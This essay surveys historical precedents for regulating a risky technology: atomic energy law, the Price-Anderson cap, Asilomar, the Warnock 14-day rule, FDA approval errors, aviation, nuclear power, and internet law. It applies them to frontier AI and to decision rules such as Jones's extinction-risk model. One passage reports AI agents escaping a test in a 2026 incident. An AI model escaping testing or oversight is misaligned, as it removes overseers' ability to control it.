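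The staff of Congress's Joint Committee considered putting promotion and safety in separate agencies but advised against it, because there were too few qualified people to staff a separate regulator. A government that wants one office to both promote its AI industry and test that industry's models would face the same conflict between those goals, and might well justify it by citing the same shortage. The Joint Committee itself repeatedly pressed the commission to build reactors faster, and no other committee seriously challenged its control of the subject until about 1970, according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The committee lasted until 1977. Concentrating information in one committee helped Congress learn quickly, but that committee came to want the technology to succeed.

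### The 1957 liability cap

Private companies still hesitated to build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them. Insurers would offer at most $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other industry could get but far less than a serious accident might cost. General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a power station already under construction unless the government took on some of the risk.

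Wellock reports that a government laboratory, at the Joint Committee's request, had put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Experts guessed that the chance was around one in a million per reactor per year, but the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Senator Clinton Anderson settled on $500 million of government cover, a choice Walker calls "rather arbitrary", to avoid giving the industry unlimited support. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore capped an operator's liability at $560 million, or 8% of the estimated property damage. Congress could vote more money after an accident but did not have to.

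Anderson attached his bill on reactor licensing to the insurance bill that the industry wanted, so the commission had to accept public hearings on every reactor and publication of the expert committee's safety reports. AI developers may one day ask for a cap on their liability. Legislators could respond as Anderson did, by first demanding a worst-case estimate and then making the cap depend on disclosures that the industry would otherwise resist.

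The cap was meant to last ten years. Congress has extended the system five times, most recently to 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry now pays for nearly all of the coverage. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident every big reactor in the country would contribute up to about $166 million, for a total of about $16.3 billion. Operators also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radioactive material, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Supporters say the system pays victims faster and more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would. Critics call it a subsidy because companies do not insure against the worst accidents.

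The record so far favours the supporters, because the largest American claims, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million. But that record is weak evidence because disasters are rare. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan have exceeded $90 billion, and the limit for a comparable American accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. For reactors under 100 megawatts, the limit is still the $560 million set in 1957, which has lost more than nine-tenths of its value to inflation. A legislature that writes a sum of money into an AI law should index it to inflation from the start.

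### Gene splicing: a pause that scientists chose

Gene splicing joins genetic material from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put this DNA into bacteria, which then copied it. They worried that a common gut bacterium might acquire resistance to antibiotics or genes that cause cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to stop the riskiest experiments until they understood the danger better. Researchers in universities and companies observed the pause for several months, though no law required it.

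About 140 people, mostly biologists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while the most dangerous permitted experiments needed sealed rooms and specially weakened bacteria. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants, but companies that took no federal money did not have to comply.

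Elected officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, were not satisfied with the self-governance by scientists for which Asilomar is often remembered. On the day the NIH published its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a special hearing on gene splicing. The city council then suspended the riskier experiments and asked a review board of residents to recommend rules. The board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and heard scientists on both sides explain their work. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let the research continue with extra conditions, including a city biohazards committee and laboratory inspections. Issues in Science and Technology credits this process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. The universities would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the ordinance did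 not keep them out.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate gene splicing in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission to regulate all such work, including by companies. A rival House bill from Paul Rogers would have given the job to the health department. Members also disagreed about whether federal law should preempt local rules, because many scientists wanted one national rule and Cambridge and other cities wanted to keep their own.

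The evidence changed in June 1977, when infectious-disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills. Kennedy had dropped his by the autumn, and none became law. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in December 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

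The precautions had delayed some useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, where the attempt failed because of contamination. Researchers working with the company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead and made human insulin that same summer. The guidelines restricted this method less because their rules depended on where the DNA came from.

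The bills' failure did little harm because the danger turned out to be small. The rules did not bind private laboratories, which would have mattered if the danger had been real. Nobody knew in 1977 that the danger was small, so the outcome is weak evidence for leaving a new technology to guidelines. The episode better supports rules that are easy to revise. The NIH could relax its rules as evidence arrived, with public notice but without a vote in Congress. Kennedy's commission might have been able to do the same, but Congress would have had to amend a statute that named particular experiments.

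The pause was also limited because scientists who work openly can keep a promise to each other but cannot verify what a state does in secret. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was starting a secret programme to develop biological weapons using the new genetics.

### Embryo research: a line drawn before anyone could cross it

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Researchers developing IVF had fertilized eggs in the laboratory, and some of the embryos never went into a womb. No British law governed what scientists could do with them. In 1982 the government asked a 16-member committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend legislation. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and a developmental biologist, Anne McLaren.

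The Warnock Committee reported in 1984 without agreeing on the moral status of an embryo. Three members opposed all embryo research, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. The majority proposed a new authority to license fertility treatment and research, and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. At about that point the primitive streak forms, the structure from which the body develops. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so some members thought it was not yet an individual. Warnock accepted that biology did not dictate the exact number of days, but she wanted a limit that scientists could count and that the public could see them keep.

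Parliament nearly banned embryo research in February 1985, when the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that failed only because it ran out of time. Research bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority later that year, and scientists and patients began explaining the research to MPs. By April 1990, when the Commons voted 364 to 193 in favor of research, doctors in London had used embryo testing to help couples avoid passing on serious inherited diseases. The six-year delay after the Warnock report gave opponents time to organize, but it also let MPs see benefits of the research before they voted.

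The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence. Anyone who kept one beyond 14 days could face up to ten years in prison. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began issuing licences in 1991. Its chair may not be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those fields must be a minority of its other members. Britain thus avoided the conflict of interest that Congress had built into the Atomic Energy Commission.

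At first the limit barely affected researchers, because they could keep embryos alive for only about nine days. This made it easier for Parliament to pass. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. The New York team followed the limit as an ethical norm even though no federal law required it. By then more than a dozen countries had adopted some form of the limit.

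The Act's definition of an embryo, which relied on fertilization, was less durable. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, whom they had cloned from an adult cell without fertilization. In November 2001 a court ruled that the Act did not cover cloned human embryos, and Parliament passed a ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling. In 2008 Parliament widened the definition and let ministers extend it by regulation as science changed. The Act still does not clearly cover the embryo-like structures that scientists have since learned to make from stem cells.

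Some scientists now want to extend the limit. In November 2024 the HFEA recommended moving it to 28 days, as the Dutch Health Council had a year earlier. Many miscarriages and birth defects begin between the second and fourth weeks, a period researchers cannot study directly. After 28 days, they can use tissue from terminated pregnancies. Opponents reply that a limit is not a real limit if it is extended as soon as researchers can reach it. This objection is serious because the public accepted embryo research partly because of the limit. But only Parliament can change it, so any extension would need an open vote.

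### Testing the AI analogy

AI does not match any of the three cases on all four features.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Gene splicing, 1975 | Embryo research, 1990 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | None | Human eggs and embryos | Advanced chips for training, but nothing scarce in a finished model |
| Developers | One government at home, a few abroad | Many laboratories | Licensed clinics and laboratories | A few companies, but many more once weights are public |
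| Agreement about the danger | Strong for bombs, weak for civilian use | Strong among biologists, until evidence reduced it | Little on ethics, more on the need for a limit | Little |
| Can harm be reversed? | Not once weapons know-how spreads | Not if a harmful organism spreads | Research can stop at once | Companies can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights |

A government can count the chips that a company uses to train a frontier model, much as the Atomic Energy Commission could count uranium. The finished model is a computer file, and Vermeer finds a less encouraging precedent for controlling files in encryption software, which scrambles data so that others cannot read it. From the 1970s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software. Determined users abroad got it anyway, American companies lost sales, and weak versions made for export left security holes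 that researchers were still finding decades later. He warns that AI controls could fail in the same way if people learn to build dangerous models on ordinary computers. Rules on training have a better chance of working than controls on the finished model, and they have to apply before a developer publishes the weights.

AI is most often compared to nuclear weapons. In 2023 Sam Altman told senators that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, could be a model for AI. Critics reply that governments controlled the dangerous nuclear technology while companies lead in AI, and that no event like Hiroshima has shown what AI can do. The first objection is a strong argument against copying the 1946 Act. The army already owned the bomb factories, so Congress mostly transferred property from one government office to another. A similar law today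 would have to take models and data centres from some of the world's most valuable companies. The legislation of 1954 to 1957 is a closer match, because Congress was dealing with private companies that wanted technical freedom, public money and protection from lawsuits.

The fact that AI has had no Hiroshima is a weaker objection to the nuclear precedent than it looks. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Founding the IAEA took more than a decade, and several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they could not prevent the spread. She also questions the claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, since most proliferation crises were arguments about where that line was. Governments adopted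 the rules they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones.

In 2024, Vermeer put more weight on agreement. He argued that nuclear catastrophe was easy to describe in detail but AI catastrophe was not, and that a pause without a consensus about the risk would probably fail. Researchers and executives had signed a call for a six-month pause in 2023, and many of them ignored it. He allowed that a serious incident might change this. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave legislators a concrete example of AI agents escaping a test, and two months later the heads of three leading companies endorsed slower development. Neither event created the kind of agreement that Berg had in 1974. Berg's colleagues were also a small community with a narrow technical question, and most did not have billions of dollars at stake.

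The British case suggests that legislators can sometimes act without such agreement. Warnock's committee never settled what an embryo was, but it found a limit that people with different views could accept and that inspectors could check. A similar limit for AI would have to be as easy to measure, and developers would have to be still some way short of it when the law passed. The share of AI research that systems do without human help is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not yet measure it in the same way.

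## Precedents for the cost of error: medicines, aircraft, nuclear power and the internet

Officials who decide whether a company may sell a new product can err by allowing something harmful or useless (a Type I error) or by blocking something good (a Type II error). Delaying a good product is also a Type II error, and so is making approval so expensive that a company never develops one. Governments have regulated medicines, aircraft and nuclear power for decades and have mostly left the internet alone, so there is some evidence of the harm each error does.

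The victims are easier to see when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a dangerous drug than when it refuses a good one. Doctors can often trace injuries to a dangerous drug, and newspapers can name the dead. When the FDA refuses a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families never learn that a treatment could have saved them. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market think tank FEE, describes these patients as lying in an "invisible graveyard".

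Korzekwa (2023) observes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that regulators take the blame for bad approvals, get little credit for good ones and do not have to answer for wrong refusals. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, as saying that Congress had held more hearings criticizing drug approvals than the agency could count, but that he could not find one in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug.

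### Medicines

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, to appeal to children. The solvent was a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the product for safety, and no law required it to. A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, and the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's history, credits the public outcry with getting it passed in June 1938. The new law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it, though they could go ahead if the agency did not object in time, usually within 60 days.

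The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In the United States an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application to sell it because she thought the testing inadequate. But the 1938 law left experimental use almost unsupervised, and the company had already given 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors. About 20,000 American patients took the drug, and Seidman counts ten deformed babies born to them.

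The story became famous in July 1962 because Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee leaked it to *The Washington Post* while his drug bill was in trouble, according to the magazine Asterisk. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained control over tests on people and no longer faced a deadline. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, correctly objects that thalidomide was an effective sedative, so a rule about effectiveness would not have stopped it. But the controls on testing did address how the drug had reached American patients.

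Applications became much longer. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether patients were better off. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already on sale. From this he predicted that, without the amendments, companies would have introduced about 41 new compounds a year after 1962, close to the earlier average. They introduced about 16 a year.

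A fall of that size would be welcome if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually give up drugs that did not work, so demand for such drugs should drop in their first four years. On average, demand barely changed over that period, both before and after 1962, and he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. In Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but caused losses of $300 to $400 million from fewer drugs and less information, and about $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on prescriptions.

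Critics disputed both the count of missing drugs and the estimate of waste. The number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, before the amendments. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) adds that other countries saw a similar decline, and that companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman had a fair answer on the earlier decline, because his model reproduced the fall from 63 new compounds in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. A comparison with Britain also supports him, because a worldwide decline cannot explain why the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960 and 1961 to 0.52 times the British number from 1966 to 1971.

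Peltzman's estimate of waste is much weaker. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs that had come onto the market since 1938 on proof of safety alone. Expert panels examined more than 3,400 of them, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, and the FDA eventually judged about 30% ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years, so steady sales are poor evidence that a drug works. Peltzman also concentrated on new compounds, whereas reviewers at the American Medical Association were especially critical of products that combined old ones. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a direct reply to Peltzman, argues that without a regulator, cheap, poor trials would drive out good ones.

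At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson pressed Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman protested that he was not a pharmacologist but named two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Gieringer lists about 1,000 injury claims, roughly 100 of them severe.

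But American patients were also going without good heart drugs. The FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972, because a single sceptical official blocked them. In 1974 the agency's head of drugs retracted its earlier denials of a "drug lag". Gieringer estimates that a seven-year delay in approving beta blockers, the family that includes practolol, for preventing second heart attacks led to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, several times the toll of thalidomide and the other major drug disasters combined. The estimate is probably too high, since doctors could already prescribe an older beta blocker for this purpose, although few did so without FDA approval.

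Strictness that makes sense for a mild illness can be a serious mistake for a fatal one. The usual threshold in a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. For a trial of a given size, a lower threshold lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more good ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. The expected harm from a trial is

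½ (N·c₁·α + n·c₁) + ½ (N·c₂·β + γ·n·N·c₂)

The first half of the formula covers a useless drug and the second a good one, and each has a 50% chance. N is the number of patients with the disease, and n is the number in each arm of the trial. α is the chance of approving a useless drug, and β is the chance of rejecting a good one. c₁ is the average harm from side effects and c₂ the average harm from the disease, both on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). The last term is the harm from making every patient wait while the trial recruits more people, and γ, a very small number, sets its size. The value of c₁, 0.07, came from national health statistics. The 2015 results for five of the diseases show how much the answer varies.

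| Disease | Average harm from the disease (c₂) | Threshold with the least expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 paper puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this estimate, the standard threshold is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and roughly twice too loose for prostate cancer. The calculation assumes that half of all drugs in trials work and that this share would stay the same if the threshold changed. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence, companies would probably submit weaker drugs, and the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would then be lower than 24%.

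The FDA has not adopted such a formula, but it now reviews drugs for serious diseases differently. Between 1980 and 2022, more than half of new products used at least one special designation or faster route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Faster approval has brought back some of the first error. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* cites research showing that experts later rated most drugs approved through the conditional or accelerated routes in Canada and the United States as having low therapeutic value. Those drugs were also more likely to have serious safety problems.

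### Aircraft

Airlines wanted regulation because fear of accidents kept passengers away. At the industry's urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the Commerce Department licensed pilots, certified aircraft as fit to fly and investigated accidents. Flying was still very dangerous. In 1929, American airlines had 51 accidents, about one for every million miles flown, and 61 people died in them.

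In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, in airspace where controllers were not responsible for keeping them apart. In the spring of 1958 airliners twice collided with military jets. That August Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which gave one agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the power to make safety rules and to manage civilian and military traffic together.

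A manufacturer now needs a type certificate for each new aircraft design. To get one, it must show by analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design meets published standards. A production certificate shows that the factory can build copies that match the approved design, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Airlines need a certificate too. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order every owner to repair it or stop flying the aircraft.

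A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, has investigated accidents since 1967. It cannot make rules, so it has none of its own to defend, and it often criticizes the FAA. Courts may not admit its findings about the cause of a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Since 1976 pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs. A report usually protects them from punishment if the mistake was unintentional.

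Worldwide, aviation deaths per passenger mile fell by about 98% between 1970 and 2018, from around 5 per billion miles to about 0.1. Jet engines, better radar and flight simulators would have made flying safer under almost any law, so regulation explains only part of the decline. Regulation does not seem to have held the industry back, since air travel grew greatly over the same period.

Economic regulation did far more to hold airlines back. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board chose which airlines could fly which routes and approved their fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services, and it granted none. Congress began removing these controls in 1978. Fares fell, and flying kept getting safer. The FAA's 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land was also too restrictive. It was meant to protect people from sonic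 booms, but it limited speed instead of noise, so it covered even quiet designs. President Trump ordered the FAA to replace it in 2025.

The system has also let through serious dangers. The FAA allowed Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and its officials did not understand how forcefully a new automatic control could push the aircraft's nose down. Crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people in the kind of accident that the 1958 Act was meant to prevent. Investigators found data showing more than 15,000 close approaches between helicopters and airliners near that airport in the previous three years or so, which nobody had acted on.

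### Nuclear power

After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the cost of building reactors fell for some years, as costs usually do when engineers gain experience. Around 1970, American costs began to rise. Electricity companies still ordered record numbers of reactors in the early 1970s, but orders collapsed from about 1975. Korzekwa claims that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. In a 2017 study that Korzekwa cites on cost trends, Peter Lang calculated that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth as much if the early trends had continued. Lang's figure is extrapolated from a short period of rapid progress, so it does not measure what the rules cost.

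The rules did add to the cost. In 1971 a federal court ordered regulators to study the environmental effects of each plant properly, and they issued almost no new licences for more than a year. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators changed the requirements for plants already under construction. Builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans, at a time when rates were very high.

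But electricity demand also grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and companies cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones. In 2020 an MIT group led by Philip Eash-Gates broke the costs down by component and found that over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. South Korea's costs fell while it built similar reactors one after another under its own safety rules. Regulation probably caused some of the indirect expenses in America, since inspections and design changes need supervision. Nobody therefore has a clean estimate of its share, but a factor of ten is very hard to believe.

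With fewer reactors, power companies burned more coal and gas. Coal smoke contains fine particles that cause heart and lung disease, and its victims are as hard to identify as patients who miss a good drug. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. Lang estimated that faster construction could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths, but he assumed that construction would have kept accelerating for decades. Estimates for Germany, which shut reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, are more reliable because economists could model which power stations ran instead. In 2019 Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated that the shutdowns caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

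Opponents of nuclear power reply that such calculations leave out radioactive waste and the risk that civilian programmes help countries build bombs. They also point out that filters on coal plants could have prevented many of the same deaths. Estimates of the eventual deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands, depending on how harmful very low doses of radiation are assumed to be. Even the high estimates are far below the toll from coal. On health grounds alone, the decision to build so few reactors looks like a bad mistake. The risk of spreading weapons is harder to weigh against the deaths from coal, because a single nuclear war could kill more people.

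### The internet

Anyone could start a website in the 1990s without a licence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars American courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Someone defamed by an anonymous commenter can sue the commenter, but usually not the site. The section also protects sites that remove offensive material in good faith. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce that said the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions.

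These policies let a company with a few employees carry millions of posts without checking each one, and most of the world's largest internet companies grew up in the United States. But the country also had more venture capital and a bigger single market than its competitors, so nobody can say how much the law contributed. There is better evidence on the harm stricter rules can do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half, according to a 2022 study by the economists Rebecca Janssen, Joel Waldfogel and two colleagues. As with Peltzman's missing drugs, the loss depends on how good the lost apps were, and some of them may have misused people's data.

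The strongest criticism of the American approach comes from people it left without a remedy. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and about 1,100 men came looking for him at his home and workplace. He complained to Grindr many times. Federal courts dismissed his case in 2018 and 2019, largely because of Section 230. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that a site should keep its immunity only if it takes reasonable steps against unlawful abuse.

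Congress also left most personal data without general protection, and companies built their businesses on collecting it. Changing the rules afterwards was hard. In 2018 Congress removed Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly helped sex traffickers. Craigslist closed its personal ads to avoid the legal risk, and a government audit in 2021 found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

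### Home taping

Congress took the opposite approach to digital music. Digital audio tape, which went on sale in Japan in 1987, let people make perfect copies, and the threat of lawsuits from the music industry kept the recorders out of American shops until 1990. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a bargain between the music industry and the electronics companies, required every digital audio recorder to contain a circuit that allowed copies of an original but not copies of those copies. Manufacturers and importers paid 2% of the price of each recorder, and 3% of the price of blank tapes and discs, into a fund for musicians and music companies. In return, music companies could not sue people for copying music for their own use.

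The Act applied to machines designed or marketed mainly for recording music, which left out computers. By the late 1990s people were copying CDs onto computers and compressing the songs into small files. The record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable music player, but an appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not cover the Rio because it copied music from a computer's hard drive. The file-sharing service Napster appeared the same year. Annual American sales of recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014. Meanwhile shops sold two nearly identical kinds of blank CD, and only the kind labelled for music carried the royalty.

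Congress wrote detailed rules for the technology of 1992, and the law became almost irrelevant within seven years. The narrow definition also limited the damage, because if the Act had covered computers, every laptop and iPod might have needed a circuit designed for tape recorders.

### What made one error worse than the other

The balance between a medicine's harms and benefits depends on how ill the patient already is. A pregnant woman who wanted a sedative had little to gain from thalidomide and a great deal to lose. A patient with pancreatic cancer and no other treatment loses little by trying a drug that fails. One rule for all medicines is bound to be too strict for some patients and too loose for others.

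In aviation, approving a bad design was usually a worse mistake than delaying a good one. Passengers could not judge the danger, and if the FAA delayed a new aircraft, they could still fly on an older one with a good safety record. A crash frightened customers away from every airline, so careful companies had reason to support strict rules. Crashes were also limited in size, and investigators could learn from each one. A single AI accident might not be similarly limited, which is a problem for proposals to regulate AI like aircraft.

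Blocking nuclear power did more harm because people burned coal instead. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) describes a similar argument by the economist Casey Mulligan, that when regulators hold back a vaccine, people turn to substitutes that may be untested. The harm from blocking reactors also grew over time, because companies that built few of them learned little about building them cheaply and safely, and high costs then discouraged further orders.

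The harms of permissive internet law built up slowly and fell on people such as Herrick, who had little influence over the companies. By the time the harms were obvious, the companies were rich and the law had protected them for two decades. A legislature that starts with light rules could reduce this problem by setting a date to review them. The home taping Act did less damage than its obsolescence might suggest, because people could switch to machines it did not cover. Developers could not avoid a licence that all of them needed before starting work, so an early mistake in writing one would do much more damage.

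## Weighing great harm against great good

A legislature could try to weigh AI by comparing expected harms, as Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat did for drug trials. But a bad drug harms only the people who take it, while some researchers think AI could kill everyone, and nobody can run a trial first. AI's possible benefits are also larger than any drug's. Legislators have to decide how much weight to give a disaster of unknown probability, and there are several rules for doing so.

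### Rules for deciding under uncertainty

The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of gaining a country $100 billion and a 10% chance of losing it $500 billion. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or $40 billion, so a legislator who decides by expected value would approve it. One advantage of this method is that people must state their numbers, which others can then dispute.

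The main objection is that nobody has reliable numbers for AI. A very large stake can also outweigh everything else, however small its probability. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Haggstrom worries a great deal about extinction, but he wrote in 2016 that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took this claim literally.

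The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before science is certain about a harm. In the weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 wanted a stronger form, in which whoever proposes a risky activity must prove that it is safe. American drug companies have worked under something like the strong form since 1962.

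The weak form is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open how much to spend and on what. Optimists about AI can accept it and still think precaution is premature. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments on both sides, describes optimists who think other catastrophic threats matter more. Others argue that if the danger is centuries away, people alive then will be better placed to deal with it. That argument has become much weaker, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts typically expect AGI this century.

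The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle. Regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a legislator who must avoid every unproven danger can do neither. This matters for AI because either choice may lead to catastrophe. A very capable system could help an attacker design a virus, or help a government develop a vaccine in time. If developers must prove that their systems are safe, they can reply that nobody has proved it safe to do without them. But developers hold the evidence, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof mostly on them. For example, METR could learn how fast Anthropic was moving only because the company gave it access.

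A legislator could also ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who lived this way would never cross a road or board an aeroplane to take a better job. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, thought it sensible only when nobody can estimate the probabilities, people care little about doing better than the safe option, and the other options could end intolerably.

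AI meets these conditions only in part. The probabilities are hard to estimate, but a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about the benefits that the cautious option would give up. The cautious option may not be safe either. If humanity could also die out in a war or an engineered pandemic that AI would have prevented, building AI and banning it have the same worst result, and maximin favors neither. To compare the two dangers, legislators need at least rough estimates of both.

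### Jones's rule for a yearly risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster economic growth. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that he published in a journal in 2024, the simplest model has one decision, which is how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year consumption per person grows at a rate g, so it rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year also brings a probability δ that everybody dies, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the algebra short, Jones supposes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Expected welfare is

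EU(T) = e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Here N is the population, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets each year from consuming c, with death counted as zero. Running the AI slightly longer destroys a share δ of all this in expectation, and it raises consumption by a share g. The best stopping point comes when the loss equals the gain, that is when δ·u(c) = g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. N and ρ drop out because they multiply both sides. Dividing by c·u′(c) gives

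δ · v(c) = g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI is therefore worthwhile as long as the annual risk times v(c) is less than the growth gained.

American officials value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, that is $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption of $40,000. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, the benefit exceeds the loss from a 1% annual extinction risk, which is 1% × 6 = 6%. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, which exceeds the benefit. The break-even risk is about 1.7%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and he chose them to show that a small change in risk can reverse the answer.

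The model's assumption that consumption would not grow at all without AI favors AI. If consumption would have grown by 2% a year anyway, AI adds only 8 percentage points, and the break-even risk falls to roughly 1.3%.

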